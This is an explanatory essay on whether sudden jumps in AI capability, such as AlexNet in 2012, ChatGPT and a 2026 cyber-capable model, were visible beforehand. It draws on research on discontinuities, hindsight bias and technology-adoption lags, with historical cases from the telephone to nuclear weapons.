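# Were sudden jumps in AI capability visible beforehand in prototypes and niche products?

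## What counts as a sudden jump and what counts as an earlier sign

People have called several advances in artificial intelligence (AI) sudden: image recognition in 2012, the board game Go in 2016, the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and research mathematics and software hacking in 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that ChatGPT signed up a million users in the five days after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Yet two months later Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, called it "nothing revolutionary" (Fortune, 2023), and OpenAI had been offering software developers the same basic models for almost a year.

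Both reactions make sense, because most of the public had never used such a system, while the specialists had read the papers. The factual question for each of these advances is what a careful outsider could have seen beforehand, and how long beforehand. The answers bear on an old dispute over whether AI progress is gradual or abrupt, and on how harshly to judge forecasters who missed something. Here, a *precursor* is a public, dated paper, demonstration or product that showed a weaker form of a capability before the jump. The *lead time* is the interval between the precursor and the jump.

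### Three kinds of surprise

A surprise in measured performance occurs when a system scores well above what past progress would have led people to expect. The score usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. A surprise in adoption occurs when far more people use a technology than anyone expected, or use it far sooner. A surprise in public attention occurs when journalists, officials and ordinary people suddenly notice a capability, regardless of how its scores or sales have changed.

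ChatGPT was mostly a surprise in adoption. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of its predecessors. OpenAI had trained it much as it trained InstructGPT, a model it released in January 2022, with some conversational data added and a chat window in front. The people who knew the model best did not foresee the uptake either. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said months later that the team still did not know what was driving it. So knowing how capable a system is gives little help in guessing how many people will want it. (One reservation: the benchmarks of 2022 did not test how easy a model was to talk to, and the added conversational data seems to have helped a great deal with exactly that.)

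Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, brought a different mix of jumps in attention and performance. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Officials in several countries met with banks, and by early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security practitioners were calmer, and some thought the wider response overblown. But performance jumped as well as attention. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June, and its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the model about seven months ahead of trend at one skill, writing code that exploits a known flaw.

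An early sign of one kind of surprise may be useless for predicting another. Anyone who tried OpenAI's models in early 2022 had good evidence of what ChatGPT would be able to do, but almost none that a million people would sign up for it.

### Measuring a jump in years

To compare cases, we need a way to measure how sudden a jump is. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, defines a *discontinuity* as a step in a measured trend. Its size is the number of years of earlier progress that the step equals. For example, if a score has been rising by 2 points a year and then gains 30 points at once, the discontinuity is 15 years.

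Data points rarely arrive "at once", so the full sum takes off the time that actually passed:

size of jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ past gain per year) − years since the last data point

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been improving by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth of progress all at once does not count as a discontinuity (AI Impacts, 2019).

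The arithmetic is simple, but two choices come before it, and either can change the answer enormously.

Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump depends partly on the metric. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but they may not have been progress at all in energy per dollar (the evidence there is weak). The metric also matters for Mythos Preview, a smaller case. The model was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, on an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing. Epoch AI could not establish a jump in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations did rise to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in usage credits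 to the search, and the number of flaws found depends on spending as well as the searcher's skill.

Whether something counts as a sudden jump also depends on the choice of baseline, the earlier trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume ship sizes grow exponentially. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead if we fit the same history with a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster.

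AI has a case just as awkward. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, by a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). In Epoch AI's table of scores, the best model in the summer of 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130.0. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and it scored 136.6. That is a gain of 6.6 points in twelve weeks. How many months of progress did it amount to? Four defensible baselines give four answers, after subtraction of the twelve weeks:

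| Baseline trend | Points per year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3 | about 24 months |
| Best non-reasoning models, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | about 10 months |
| All leading models, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | about 7 months |
| Best reasoning models, from September 2024 | 14 | about 3 months |

The 8-point figure comes from Epoch AI's later extension of the index, and its earliest data are very uncertain. The 14-point trend uses only data from o1-mini onwards, so no forecaster could have used it beforehand. The jump looks small against that trend because the trend already reflects the new pace. The 6.6-point gain is also uncertain, since the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133 to 138.

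The arrival of reasoning models probably brought both a sudden jump and faster progress on most measures of AI capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. On three of the measures, the best fit was two separate lines, with a one-off jump where reasoning models begin and progress two to three times faster after it. On the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best, though that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

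Whatever the baseline, measuring a jump in years of progress assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 55% correct and going from 90% to 95% are both gains of five points, but the second halves the errors. An index like Epoch AI's gets its spacing from an assumed S-shaped curve that links ability to test scores. A different curve would leave the models in much the same order but change the gaps between them. Claims that one model was ahead of another are therefore safer than claims about how far ahead it was.

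The measure is still useful, but a jump's size in years means little unless it comes with the metric and the baseline, and the baseline should contain only data from before the jump. AI Impacts sensibly calls a discontinuity "robust" only when the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be a clear departure from it. Its thresholds fit AI less well. It ignores jumps of less than ten years, while the index in the table covers barely five years in total, so months are the realistic unit for recent AI.

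### Where an outsider could have looked

A capability usually emerges in stages. First, someone argues or proves that a method could work, but no working system exists yet. Next comes a *working demonstration*, the first public showing that the method works at all, however poorly. Then someone publishes a numerical measurement that other people can check and compare. The next stage is *niche deployment*, in which a small group with special needs uses the capability despite its faults because it is useful enough to them, and the last is wide use.

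The large language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and InstructGPT followed in January 2022. Developers were building on these models well before ChatGPT gave the public a chat interface.

The stages support different forecasts. A principle doesn't show when a capability will arrive. A demonstration shows that the capability is possible but gives little evidence about its price or reliability. Estimating a rate of progress requires at least two measurements on the same scale, and so does *trend extrapolation*, which is a forecast made by continuing the past rate of change. Niche deployment is the best early evidence about adoption, because somebody is already choosing the product over the alternatives. The order of the stages can vary, since a tool may have paying users for years before anyone publishes a score for it. A company may also pass through several stages in private.

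For any one jump, then, five questions recover most of what there was to see:

1. What was the earliest public version that worked?
2. What was the best earlier number on the same measure?
3. Who was already using it in a niche?
4. What did trend extrapolation give?
5. Who said so in writing beforehand?

Question 2 requires the same measure for both systems because comparing a new system's best score with an old system's score on a harder or easier test would be misleading. Question 5 asks whether anyone wrote down the forecast that the earlier material seems to support. If nobody did, despite plenty of material from the first four questions, perhaps the experts were careless, or perhaps the material looks like a warning only to people who know what came next.

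### Hindsight bias

Psychologists have long studied the worry behind that last possibility in experiments. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on a little-known event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff split the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage with a final sentence saying how the event had really ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

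Across several events and groups of students, Fischhoff made 24 comparisons between people who had been told an outcome and people who had not. In all 24, the average estimate of the outcome's likelihood was higher among those who had been told it, whether or not it was true, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, students who were told no outcome gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. Being told an outcome roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely to begin with.

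Fischhoff's second result matters more to anyone looking for precursors, because it suggests that knowing the ending changed which facts looked like signs. He asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British won rated it 5.8, compared with 4.3 among those who weren't told the ending and 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas won.

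The students also could not undo this by trying. Fischhoff told a new group to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When another group guessed what uninformed students elsewhere had said, their estimates were 8.7 points too high. Fischhoff traces the idea partly to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's work on Pearl Harbor. He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that people afterwards blamed the naval commander there for missing signals that had been "buried in noise".

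The 1975 result is less solid than its fame suggests, at least in this exact form. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and got a pooled effect of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, has a very similar design, so the two may not be fully independent. However, five decades of studies in medicine, law, patents and elsewhere support the bias, and Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), surveys them. It seems safe to believe that the bias exists, but not to rely on any particular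 estimate of its size.

The same retrospective finds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it. Resolving to be careful is therefore not enough, and protection against the bias has to come from limiting what counts as evidence.

Only dated public material counts as an earlier sign. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that a private trial had given the team some confidence that people would enjoy it. The trial was a real sign, but no outsider could have seen it, and a recollection given after the success would be weak evidence anyway. The Epoch Capabilities Index can be used to measure the September 2024 jump in retrospect, but it doesn't count as an earlier sign because the paper that sets out its method dates from December 2025.

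Demonstrations that were not followed by a jump also count. If five jumps each had a striking demonstration two years earlier, but fifty equally striking demonstrations had no jump in the two years after them, a new demonstration would precede a jump about one time in eleven. A precursor without the expected jump inside the stated time is a *false alarm*, and the cases include self-driving cars so that false alarms are counted. The remaining cases were chosen because people found them sudden, much as AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they cannot show how often AI progress jumps in general.

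Finally, people can foresee that something will happen without foreseeing when it will happen or how large it will be. Schulman correctly expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but by his own account he did not expect anything like the popularity it reached. A single score for whether he foresaw its success would hide either what he got right or what he got wrong.

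## How long past technologies were visible before they spread or jumped

Most technologies now in wide use had working versions decades earlier. The *invention-to-adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's first working version and its wide use, and a long lag gives observers plenty of notice that the technology is possible. But a few technical records have advanced by more than a century's worth of earlier progress in a single step, and the public warning before those jumps in performance ranged from more than a decade to almost nothing.

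### From invention to wide use

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), by Gross, Hanna and colleagues, measured the lag between invention and wide use for thirteen technologies, from the car and the cash card to nuclear power. It dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype, and wide use to the year when the number in use (or installed capacity, for power stations) first reached 20% of its peak. The median lag was 32 years, and the range was from 20 years for liquid-crystal televisions to 69 for cars. A good part of the lag came before the products went on sale, since the time from invention to market introduction ranged from 5 to 37 years, with a median of 18.

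The 37-year figure is for solar panels, and it omits an earlier niche use. Physicists had known of the underlying effect since the late 1870s, and Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell in 1954. A year later, it used a panel of these cells to power telephone lines in Georgia. Gross and colleagues date the start of the market to 1991 because they track panels connected to the German grid.

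The lag for cars depends heavily on how wide use is defined. Here it means 20% of peak use, which puts the lag at 69 years, from 1885 to 1954. Americans had 53 million household vehicles in 1954, about a fifth of the 258 million they had in 2014. Cars were already familiar in the 1920s, but their number kept growing for most of the century, which raised the 20% threshold and produced a result that surprised the researchers. The same definition can make the lag look too short for a product that is still spreading, because its use has not yet peaked. LED light bulbs had not reached the threshold even by this lenient measure, so their recorded lag of 24 years is a minimum.

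Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured a narrower period for sixteen technologies. This "formative phase" starts when a firm begins to sell a technology in series instead of as a one-off, and ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted it. It lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for a process used in oil refineries to 85 for the stationary steam engine. Without the steam engine, the average falls below 18. When they used the earliest available start and the latest available end for each technology, the average rose to 75 years.

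Marketing researchers usually measure the time to *sales take-off*, the point at which adoption turns from slow to rapid growth. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied thirty products sold in the United States over 150 years. They argue that early sales are low because the first versions are primitive. Later papers give slightly different figures for the products' average time from invention to first sale, with Bento and Wilson reporting 30 years and others 28. The lower figure is probably right, since *Incubation of an industry*, a later paper that Agarwal co-wrote, puts the average at 26 to 28 years across this study and one other. Take-off came about 14 years after first sale. The dates that Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007) list for thirty products in *Creating Growth in New Markets* also give an average of 14 years.

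A few technologies appear in more than one of these datasets, which allows a direct comparison of the clocks. All figures are in years:

| Technology | Invention to 20% of peak use (Gross and colleagues) | Serial sale to 2.5% of potential users (Bento and Wilson) | First sale to take-off (from dates in Bayus and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 69 | 23 | 19 |
| Mobile phone | 29 | 14 | 3 |
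| Home video recorder | 27 | – | 6 |
| Wind power | 40 | 15 | – |
| Nuclear power | 39 | 13 | – |

Mobile phones had been possible since the prototype of 1970, but an outsider could have watched them on sale for only three years before the boom. Claims that technologies take thirty years to spread usually count from the prototype, so they overstate how long anyone had been looking at an actual product.

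The personal computer was visible for longer before it spread. The first commercial versions appeared in 1974, so anyone who followed electronics could have bought one eight years before sales jumped. Prices then fell by about a fifth a year, and new firms kept entering the business while sales were still small. In 1982, sales nearly quadrupled to more than 3 million machines.

Most people do not follow electronics, though. *Take-off Disruption*, a set of course notes, summarises a 1997 study of consumer durables by Golder and Tellis, who found that sales of the average product took off six years after its launch, when only 1.7% of households had bought one. If that is at all typical, the rise in sales will look sudden to nearly all households, even if the product has been in the shops for years.

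The lags are even longer when measured from the first idea. *Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) followed 29 radical innovations from initial concept to mass market and found that this took an average of at least 50 years. It also found that 76% of the firms that first commercialised an innovation failed to launch it in the broader market. Outsiders who followed one of these innovations by following the company that first sold it could therefore have wrongly concluded, when the company failed, that the idea had failed too.

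### Burglar alarms and weather charts

The usual picture of how a technology spreads is an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling-off. Ortt and Schoormans (2004), in *The pattern of development and diffusion of breakthrough communication technologies*, argue that the curve leaves out most of the early history. They add an "innovation phase", from invention to the first product on the market, and a "market adaptation phase", from there to take-off, in which companies launch products, withdraw them and try again. Only after that does the S-curve fit. Their evidence is the history of five technologies:

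| Technology | Invention | First commercial use | Early uses | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1837 | 1844 | Railway traffic control, news | 1850s |
| Telephone | 1863 or 1876 | 1877 | Burglar alarms, a toy for adults, calls inside a company | After the Second World War |
| Fax | 1847 | 1863 | Newspaper pictures, weather charts for ships | 1960s |
| Radio | 1896 | About 1900 | Messages to ships, amateur sets | By 1932 |
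| Television | 1925 or 1929 | 1935 | Regular broadcasts in Germany | After the Second World War |

The innovation phase, from invention to first market use, lasted between 1 and 16 years, but for the telephone and television its length depends on which date counts as the invention. Philipp Reis transmitted sound in 1863, Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated a telephone in 1876, and a burglar-alarm service in the United States was using the invention by 1877, so the telephone took either 14 years or one year to reach the market. For television, the choice is between a mechanical set in 1925 and an electronic one in 1929. Ortt and Schoormans report an average of seven to ten years for the five technologies, and these two choices of date account for the whole difference. They put the interval for radio at about four years, but their own chronology has the first radio in 1896 and firms building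 radios commercially in 1897.

Deciding who invented the telephone would not settle how much warning there was. Someone who read the scientific news in 1863 could have learned that Reis had transmitted sound, but that doesn't establish that they should have expected a telephone business. This seems predictable now mainly because we know about Bell. Historians who work backwards from a success can usually find an earlier precursor, and each one they find lengthens the measured lag between invention and spread.

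Technologies generally took off a decade or more after they were first sold. The telegraph took somewhat less time, and the fax took about a century. Before then, the fax seemed to be starting to spread several times. A commercial service linked Lyon and Paris in 1863, and newspapers sent pictures between Berlin, London and Paris in 1911. In the late 1930s, some newspapers tried to broadcast their pages to receivers in people's homes, with little success. Anyone who predicted at any of these points that the fax would be widely used within ten years would have been wrong.

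Demand for the fax finally came from Japan, where the telex, a rival way of sending text, was useless for the written language because it could handle only a limited set of letters and numerals. A fax machine could send any mark on paper. Transmission speed and quality had improved steadily since 1902, but a forecaster who tracked only those would have had no particular reason to predict that demand would come from Japan or in 1960.

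The telephone's early customers would have misled a forecaster in another way, since burglar alarms and office intercoms were little indication that a public telephone network would follow. The network seems to have grown out of telegraph offices reading telegrams to customers over the telephone instead of sending a messenger. Once many customers had a line to the same office, the office could connect two of those lines so the customers could talk to each other.

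*A technological innovation system framework to formulate niche introduction strategies for companies* (Ortt and Kamp, 2022) explains why a technology's first customers differ from later ones. The first customers may have a need that most people do not have yet, enough money to pay while the price is high, or a taste for trying new things. A niche is therefore decent evidence that a technology is valuable to some people, but much weaker evidence of how the mass market will respond to it.

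### The missing failures

All these lags come from technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, and Bento and Wilson chose technologies that had already reached a mass market. All thirty products in the Agarwal and Bayus sample led to successful new markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* Edgerton (2008) makes a broader complaint in *Invention*, that we have histories of the invention of only some of the technologies that later succeeded, and that this biases our understanding of invention.

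A forecaster looking at a new prototype wants to know the chance that it will be in wide use by some date. The lag data cannot supply that. Suppose one convincing prototype in three ever leads to wide use, and that half of those successes arrive within 32 years. The chance of wide use within 32 years is then one in six, where a careless reading of the median would suggest one in two. (The "one in three" is invented for the example. Nothing in these samples would let anyone estimate it.)

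In the markets that Agarwal and Bayus studied, the number of competing firms rose before sales did. Watching for new entrants may well be useful, but this sample also lacks failed products, so we can't tell how often firms crowd into a market that never takes off.

Leaving out technologies that have not yet spread also makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Inventors built the first wind turbines for electricity and the first electric bicycles in the 1890s, but continuous commercial production began nearly a century later, in Denmark for the turbines and in China for the bicycles. A researcher in 1950 who counted only technologies that had already succeeded would have missed both.

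Ortt and Schoormans discuss some disappointments of their own day, including videoconferencing and Videotex, an information and shopping service that used a small terminal and the telephone line. They explain these disappointments by saying the technologies were still in the market adaptation phase. Videoconferencing eventually became ordinary, while the Videotex terminal disappeared. Because the explanation fits both outcomes, it would be a testable forecast only if it included a date by which the technology should have taken off.

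### Have the lags shortened?

New products appear to take off sooner than they used to. In the list from Bayus and colleagues, the fifteen products first sold before 1945 took an average of 19 years to take off, while the fifteen first sold after that took an average of 9.

Part of this is probably selection bias, because the sample dates from around 2002 and includes only products that had taken off by then. A product launched in 1915 had nearly ninety years to take off, while one launched in 1984 had only about eighteen. The sample therefore leaves out recent products that needed longer.

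The eight products launched between 1946 and 1960 give a fairer test, because each had at least four decades in which to take off. They took 11 years on average, so the cut-off cannot explain the whole fall from 19, and some of the shortening looks real. But eight is a small sample, and the Depression and a world war may have delayed several of the products launched before them, such as the clothes dryer, which went on sale in 1935 and took off in 1950.

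Other evidence is mixed. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases in the energy technologies they studied, and they cite studies of consumer products on both sides. Gross and colleagues found that newer products in their sample had mostly spread faster, but caution that confirming this would take a larger sample. Their method is also biased towards that result, because they measure an obsolete product, such as the cathode-ray television, against its true peak and a current product against a peak that may still rise.

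How well a product fits with what already exists may predict how long it takes to spread better than its date does. Jet aircraft had a formative phase of only 7 years, and Bento and Wilson point out that such technologies could use airports, power grids or filling stations already built for earlier ones. Steam engines and early cars had to wait for much of what they needed. In the thirteen cases from Gross and colleagues, consumer products that replaced an existing one had a median lag of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for those that needed a new market and 43 for ways of generating electricity. Each group has only four or five members, so the exact gaps mean little, but the overall pattern is consistent with Bento and Wilson's observation.

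### Jumps in performance

A technology can spread slowly even if its capabilities change suddenly. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reviewed 37 trends investigated by AI Impacts (the project's main page lists 38) and found ten events that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, two telegraph cables across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile.

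About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one such jump. That share is an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even in this sample, jumps were rare, at roughly one per thousand years of recorded trend. A technology's fame did not reliably predict a jump. Penicillin, for example, caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, because those deaths were already falling quickly.

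The survey records how large the jumps were but contains much less about who expected them. We have to look at individual cases to learn that, and they differ a great deal.

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic is the most encouraging case for forecasters. Ships held it until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across non-stop in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts scores this as a jump of 351 years. But powered flight had begun in 1903, and the *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing before the First World War interrupted the contest. The Wright brothers' first machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed the best liners reached only in 1909, but it could not stay up for the roughly 1,600 miles a crossing required. Aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record, and when they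 could fly far enough to cross, the record rose by all of that progress at once.

Missiles repeated the pattern, and school physics is enough to predict the size of the jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a stone thrown at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands at a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is *v*/√2, or √(*gR*/2). For a distance of 1,600 miles, that is about 3,600 metres a second, or 7,000 knots. The fastest earlier aircraft in the military record crossed at 288 knots, so any missile that could reach the other side would have to be more than twenty times as fast.

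The Soviet R-7 reached around 10,000 knots in August 1957, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace observes that someone who followed rockets could plausibly have predicted it, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. German V-2 rockets had climbed to 175 kilometres in 1944, thirteen years earlier. But nobody could work out the date from physics alone, and military secrecy made it harder for outsiders to judge.

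In both cases the old record was the wrong thing to watch because it showed only the gradual improvement of liners, and later airliners. The technology that would overtake them had its own trend, which the record did not yet include.

The Atlantic telegraph had an excellent precursor that an observer in 1860 could reasonably have thought a false alarm. Telegraph lines had worked on land since 1844, so the principle was well known, and repeated failures to lay an ocean cable were public too. The cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send one message of 98 words, but for a short message it beat a ship by more than a week, and people celebrated in the streets. It failed after about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, and suspects that the persistence of one promoter, Cyrus Field, may have shifted the date by years.

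The jump in superconductors was visible beforehand for a much shorter time, and only to physicists. These materials lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. From 1911, the highest known such temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists took the standard theory, from 1957, to rule out anything above roughly 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. This was only modestly ahead of the trend, a jump of 26 years by AI Impacts' count, but people at the time believed ceramics were the wrong sort of material. The following year a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and by 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

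Extrapolating the old trend would have failed badly here, and expert theory was misleading. The useful precursor was the odd material of 1986, whose promise a specialist could have recognised despite its unremarkable score. The case also fits a wider pattern. Grace counted fifteen trends in which the pace of progress changed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, one jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

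Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, had about 4,500 times its power. Studying explosives, however closely, would not have helped anyone foresee this jump. But the underlying physics was public. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their evidence for nuclear fission in January 1939, and any physicist could see that the energy in a nucleus was vastly greater than the energy in a chemical bond. It was still unclear whether anyone could release that energy in a bomb, and the people who found out were working in secret.

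The public also saw no weak early version of the atomic bomb. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a bomb cannot start out slightly better than dynamite and improve from there. Physicists had six and a half years' notice from the published principle, but no public demonstration of a working bomb gave anyone outside the project advance notice.

Civilian nuclear power rests on the same physics as the atomic bomb but took far longer to arrive. Gross and colleagues date its invention to 1941 and its wide use in France to 1980. Knowing in 1941 that reactors would take 39 years to spread would not have helped a forecaster anticipate the bomb in 1945.

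## Image recognition in 2012

Researchers built ImageNet by collecting more than 14 million photographs from the web and paying online workers to sort them into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest using 1,000 of those categories. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran it on new ones whose labels the organisers had withheld.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers could afford to label only one object in each picture. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, with nothing to indicate which object was the labelled one. The organisers therefore allowed programs five answers per picture. The *top-5 error* is the share of pictures for which none of the five matches the label.

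| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | University of Amsterdam | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | University of Tokyo | 26.2% |

People now call the Toronto network AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, who built it with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Without their entry, 2012 would have looked like a year without progress. The runner-up did slightly worse than Xerox had when it won the year before, and Xerox's own 2012 entry had an error rate of 27.1%.

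### The size of the jump

The winning entry's error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, and by 9.4 points the year after. At the earlier pace, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity (a step in the trend, measured in years of earlier progress) was about 3 years.

A percentage point means more when few errors are left, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* repeats the calculation with two other measures. Using the logarithm of the error gives 4 years, and using one divided by the error gives 6 years.

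All three figures rest on a single year's change, which is itself doubtful because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011. On the 2010 test pictures, which allow a cleaner comparison, the best published error fell from 28.2% to 25.7% in 2011, and AlexNet got 17.0%. If we treat these results as a year apart, the jump equals between 2.5 and 5 years of progress. The jump is larger if we use the rate of progress from 2010 to 2012 without AlexNet. The best error would then have fallen by only one point a year, and at that pace AlexNet's 9.8-point lead over the runner-up equals nearly ten years of progress.

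The winning error fell by 36% from 2011 to 2012, compared with only 9% the year before. But it kept falling by about a third each year from 2012 to 2017, so the 2012 drop hardly stands out against the later pace. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning errors of 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest. (A trained person gets about 5% wrong.) Constantin (2017), reviewing deep learning's effect on AI's measured performance, saw a roughly straight line in the logarithm of the error, with a break in 2012. However, one earlier yearly change is too little data to show whether 2012 was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress.

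### What AlexNet combined

A neural network is made up of many simple units linked together. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. During training, the computer compares the network's answer for a picture with the correct label, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

AlexNet was a *convolutional* network. In such a network, each unit in the early layers receives only a small patch of the picture, and the network reuses the same weights at every position. It therefore has far fewer weights to learn, and if it learns to detect a diagonal edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere. Later layers combine edges into larger shapes, and the last layer gives a probability for each category. AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, with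 60 million weights in total.

For rival programs, researchers designed the features to measure by hand, such as the directions of edges in each part of the picture. The programs learned only how to sort pictures by those measurements.

Training a network this large took an enormous number of multiplications. Krizhevsky and his colleagues used graphics processors, which were made for video games and do many small calculations in parallel. They split the network across two processors because it did not fit in the memory of one. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that training took five to six days.

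The third ingredient was ImageNet. A network with 60 million adjustable numbers can memorise a small set of pictures without learning anything general from them, and until shortly before, labelled collections had held only tens of thousands of images. ImageNet's 1.2 million were still too few, so the team trained on random crops and mirror images of them. They also used *dropout*, a new technique that randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training so that no unit can depend on particular others.

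A single network of this kind got 18.2% of the pictures wrong, 8 percentage points better than the runner-up. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered the error rate to 16.4%, and a version with extra training data reached 15.3%.

### Digits, cheques and traffic signs

Convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012. Guinness World Records lists one that Yann LeCun and his colleagues built at Bell Labs in 1989 as the *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*.

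Convolutional networks also had a niche deployment. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, describes a system that found the amount on a bank cheque, cut it into characters and read them with a convolutional network called LeNet-5. In tests it read 50% of cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected the other 49%. This made it worth paying for because mistakes were rare and clerks could handle the rejects. A bank began using it in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a month.

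LeNet-5 worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels and had about 90,000 parameters, while AlexNet had nearly 700 times as many. The cheque reader showed that the method was sound and commercially useful, but it gave almost no indication of when the method would work on photographs. Anyone who had predicted from it that this would happen within ten years would have been wrong.

The closer precursors began when researchers moved to graphics processors. In 2010, *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors* (Scherer, Schulz and Behnke) reported that these chips made training about a hundred times faster. That year, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, used the same kind of chip to set a record for recognizing handwritten digits.

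In 2011 Cireşan's team won a contest to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) compared the entries with people on the same images. The team's convolutional networks got 99.46% right, compared with 99.22% for the best person and an average of 98.84% for 32 people. LeCun's group, which also used a convolutional network, came second among the machines.

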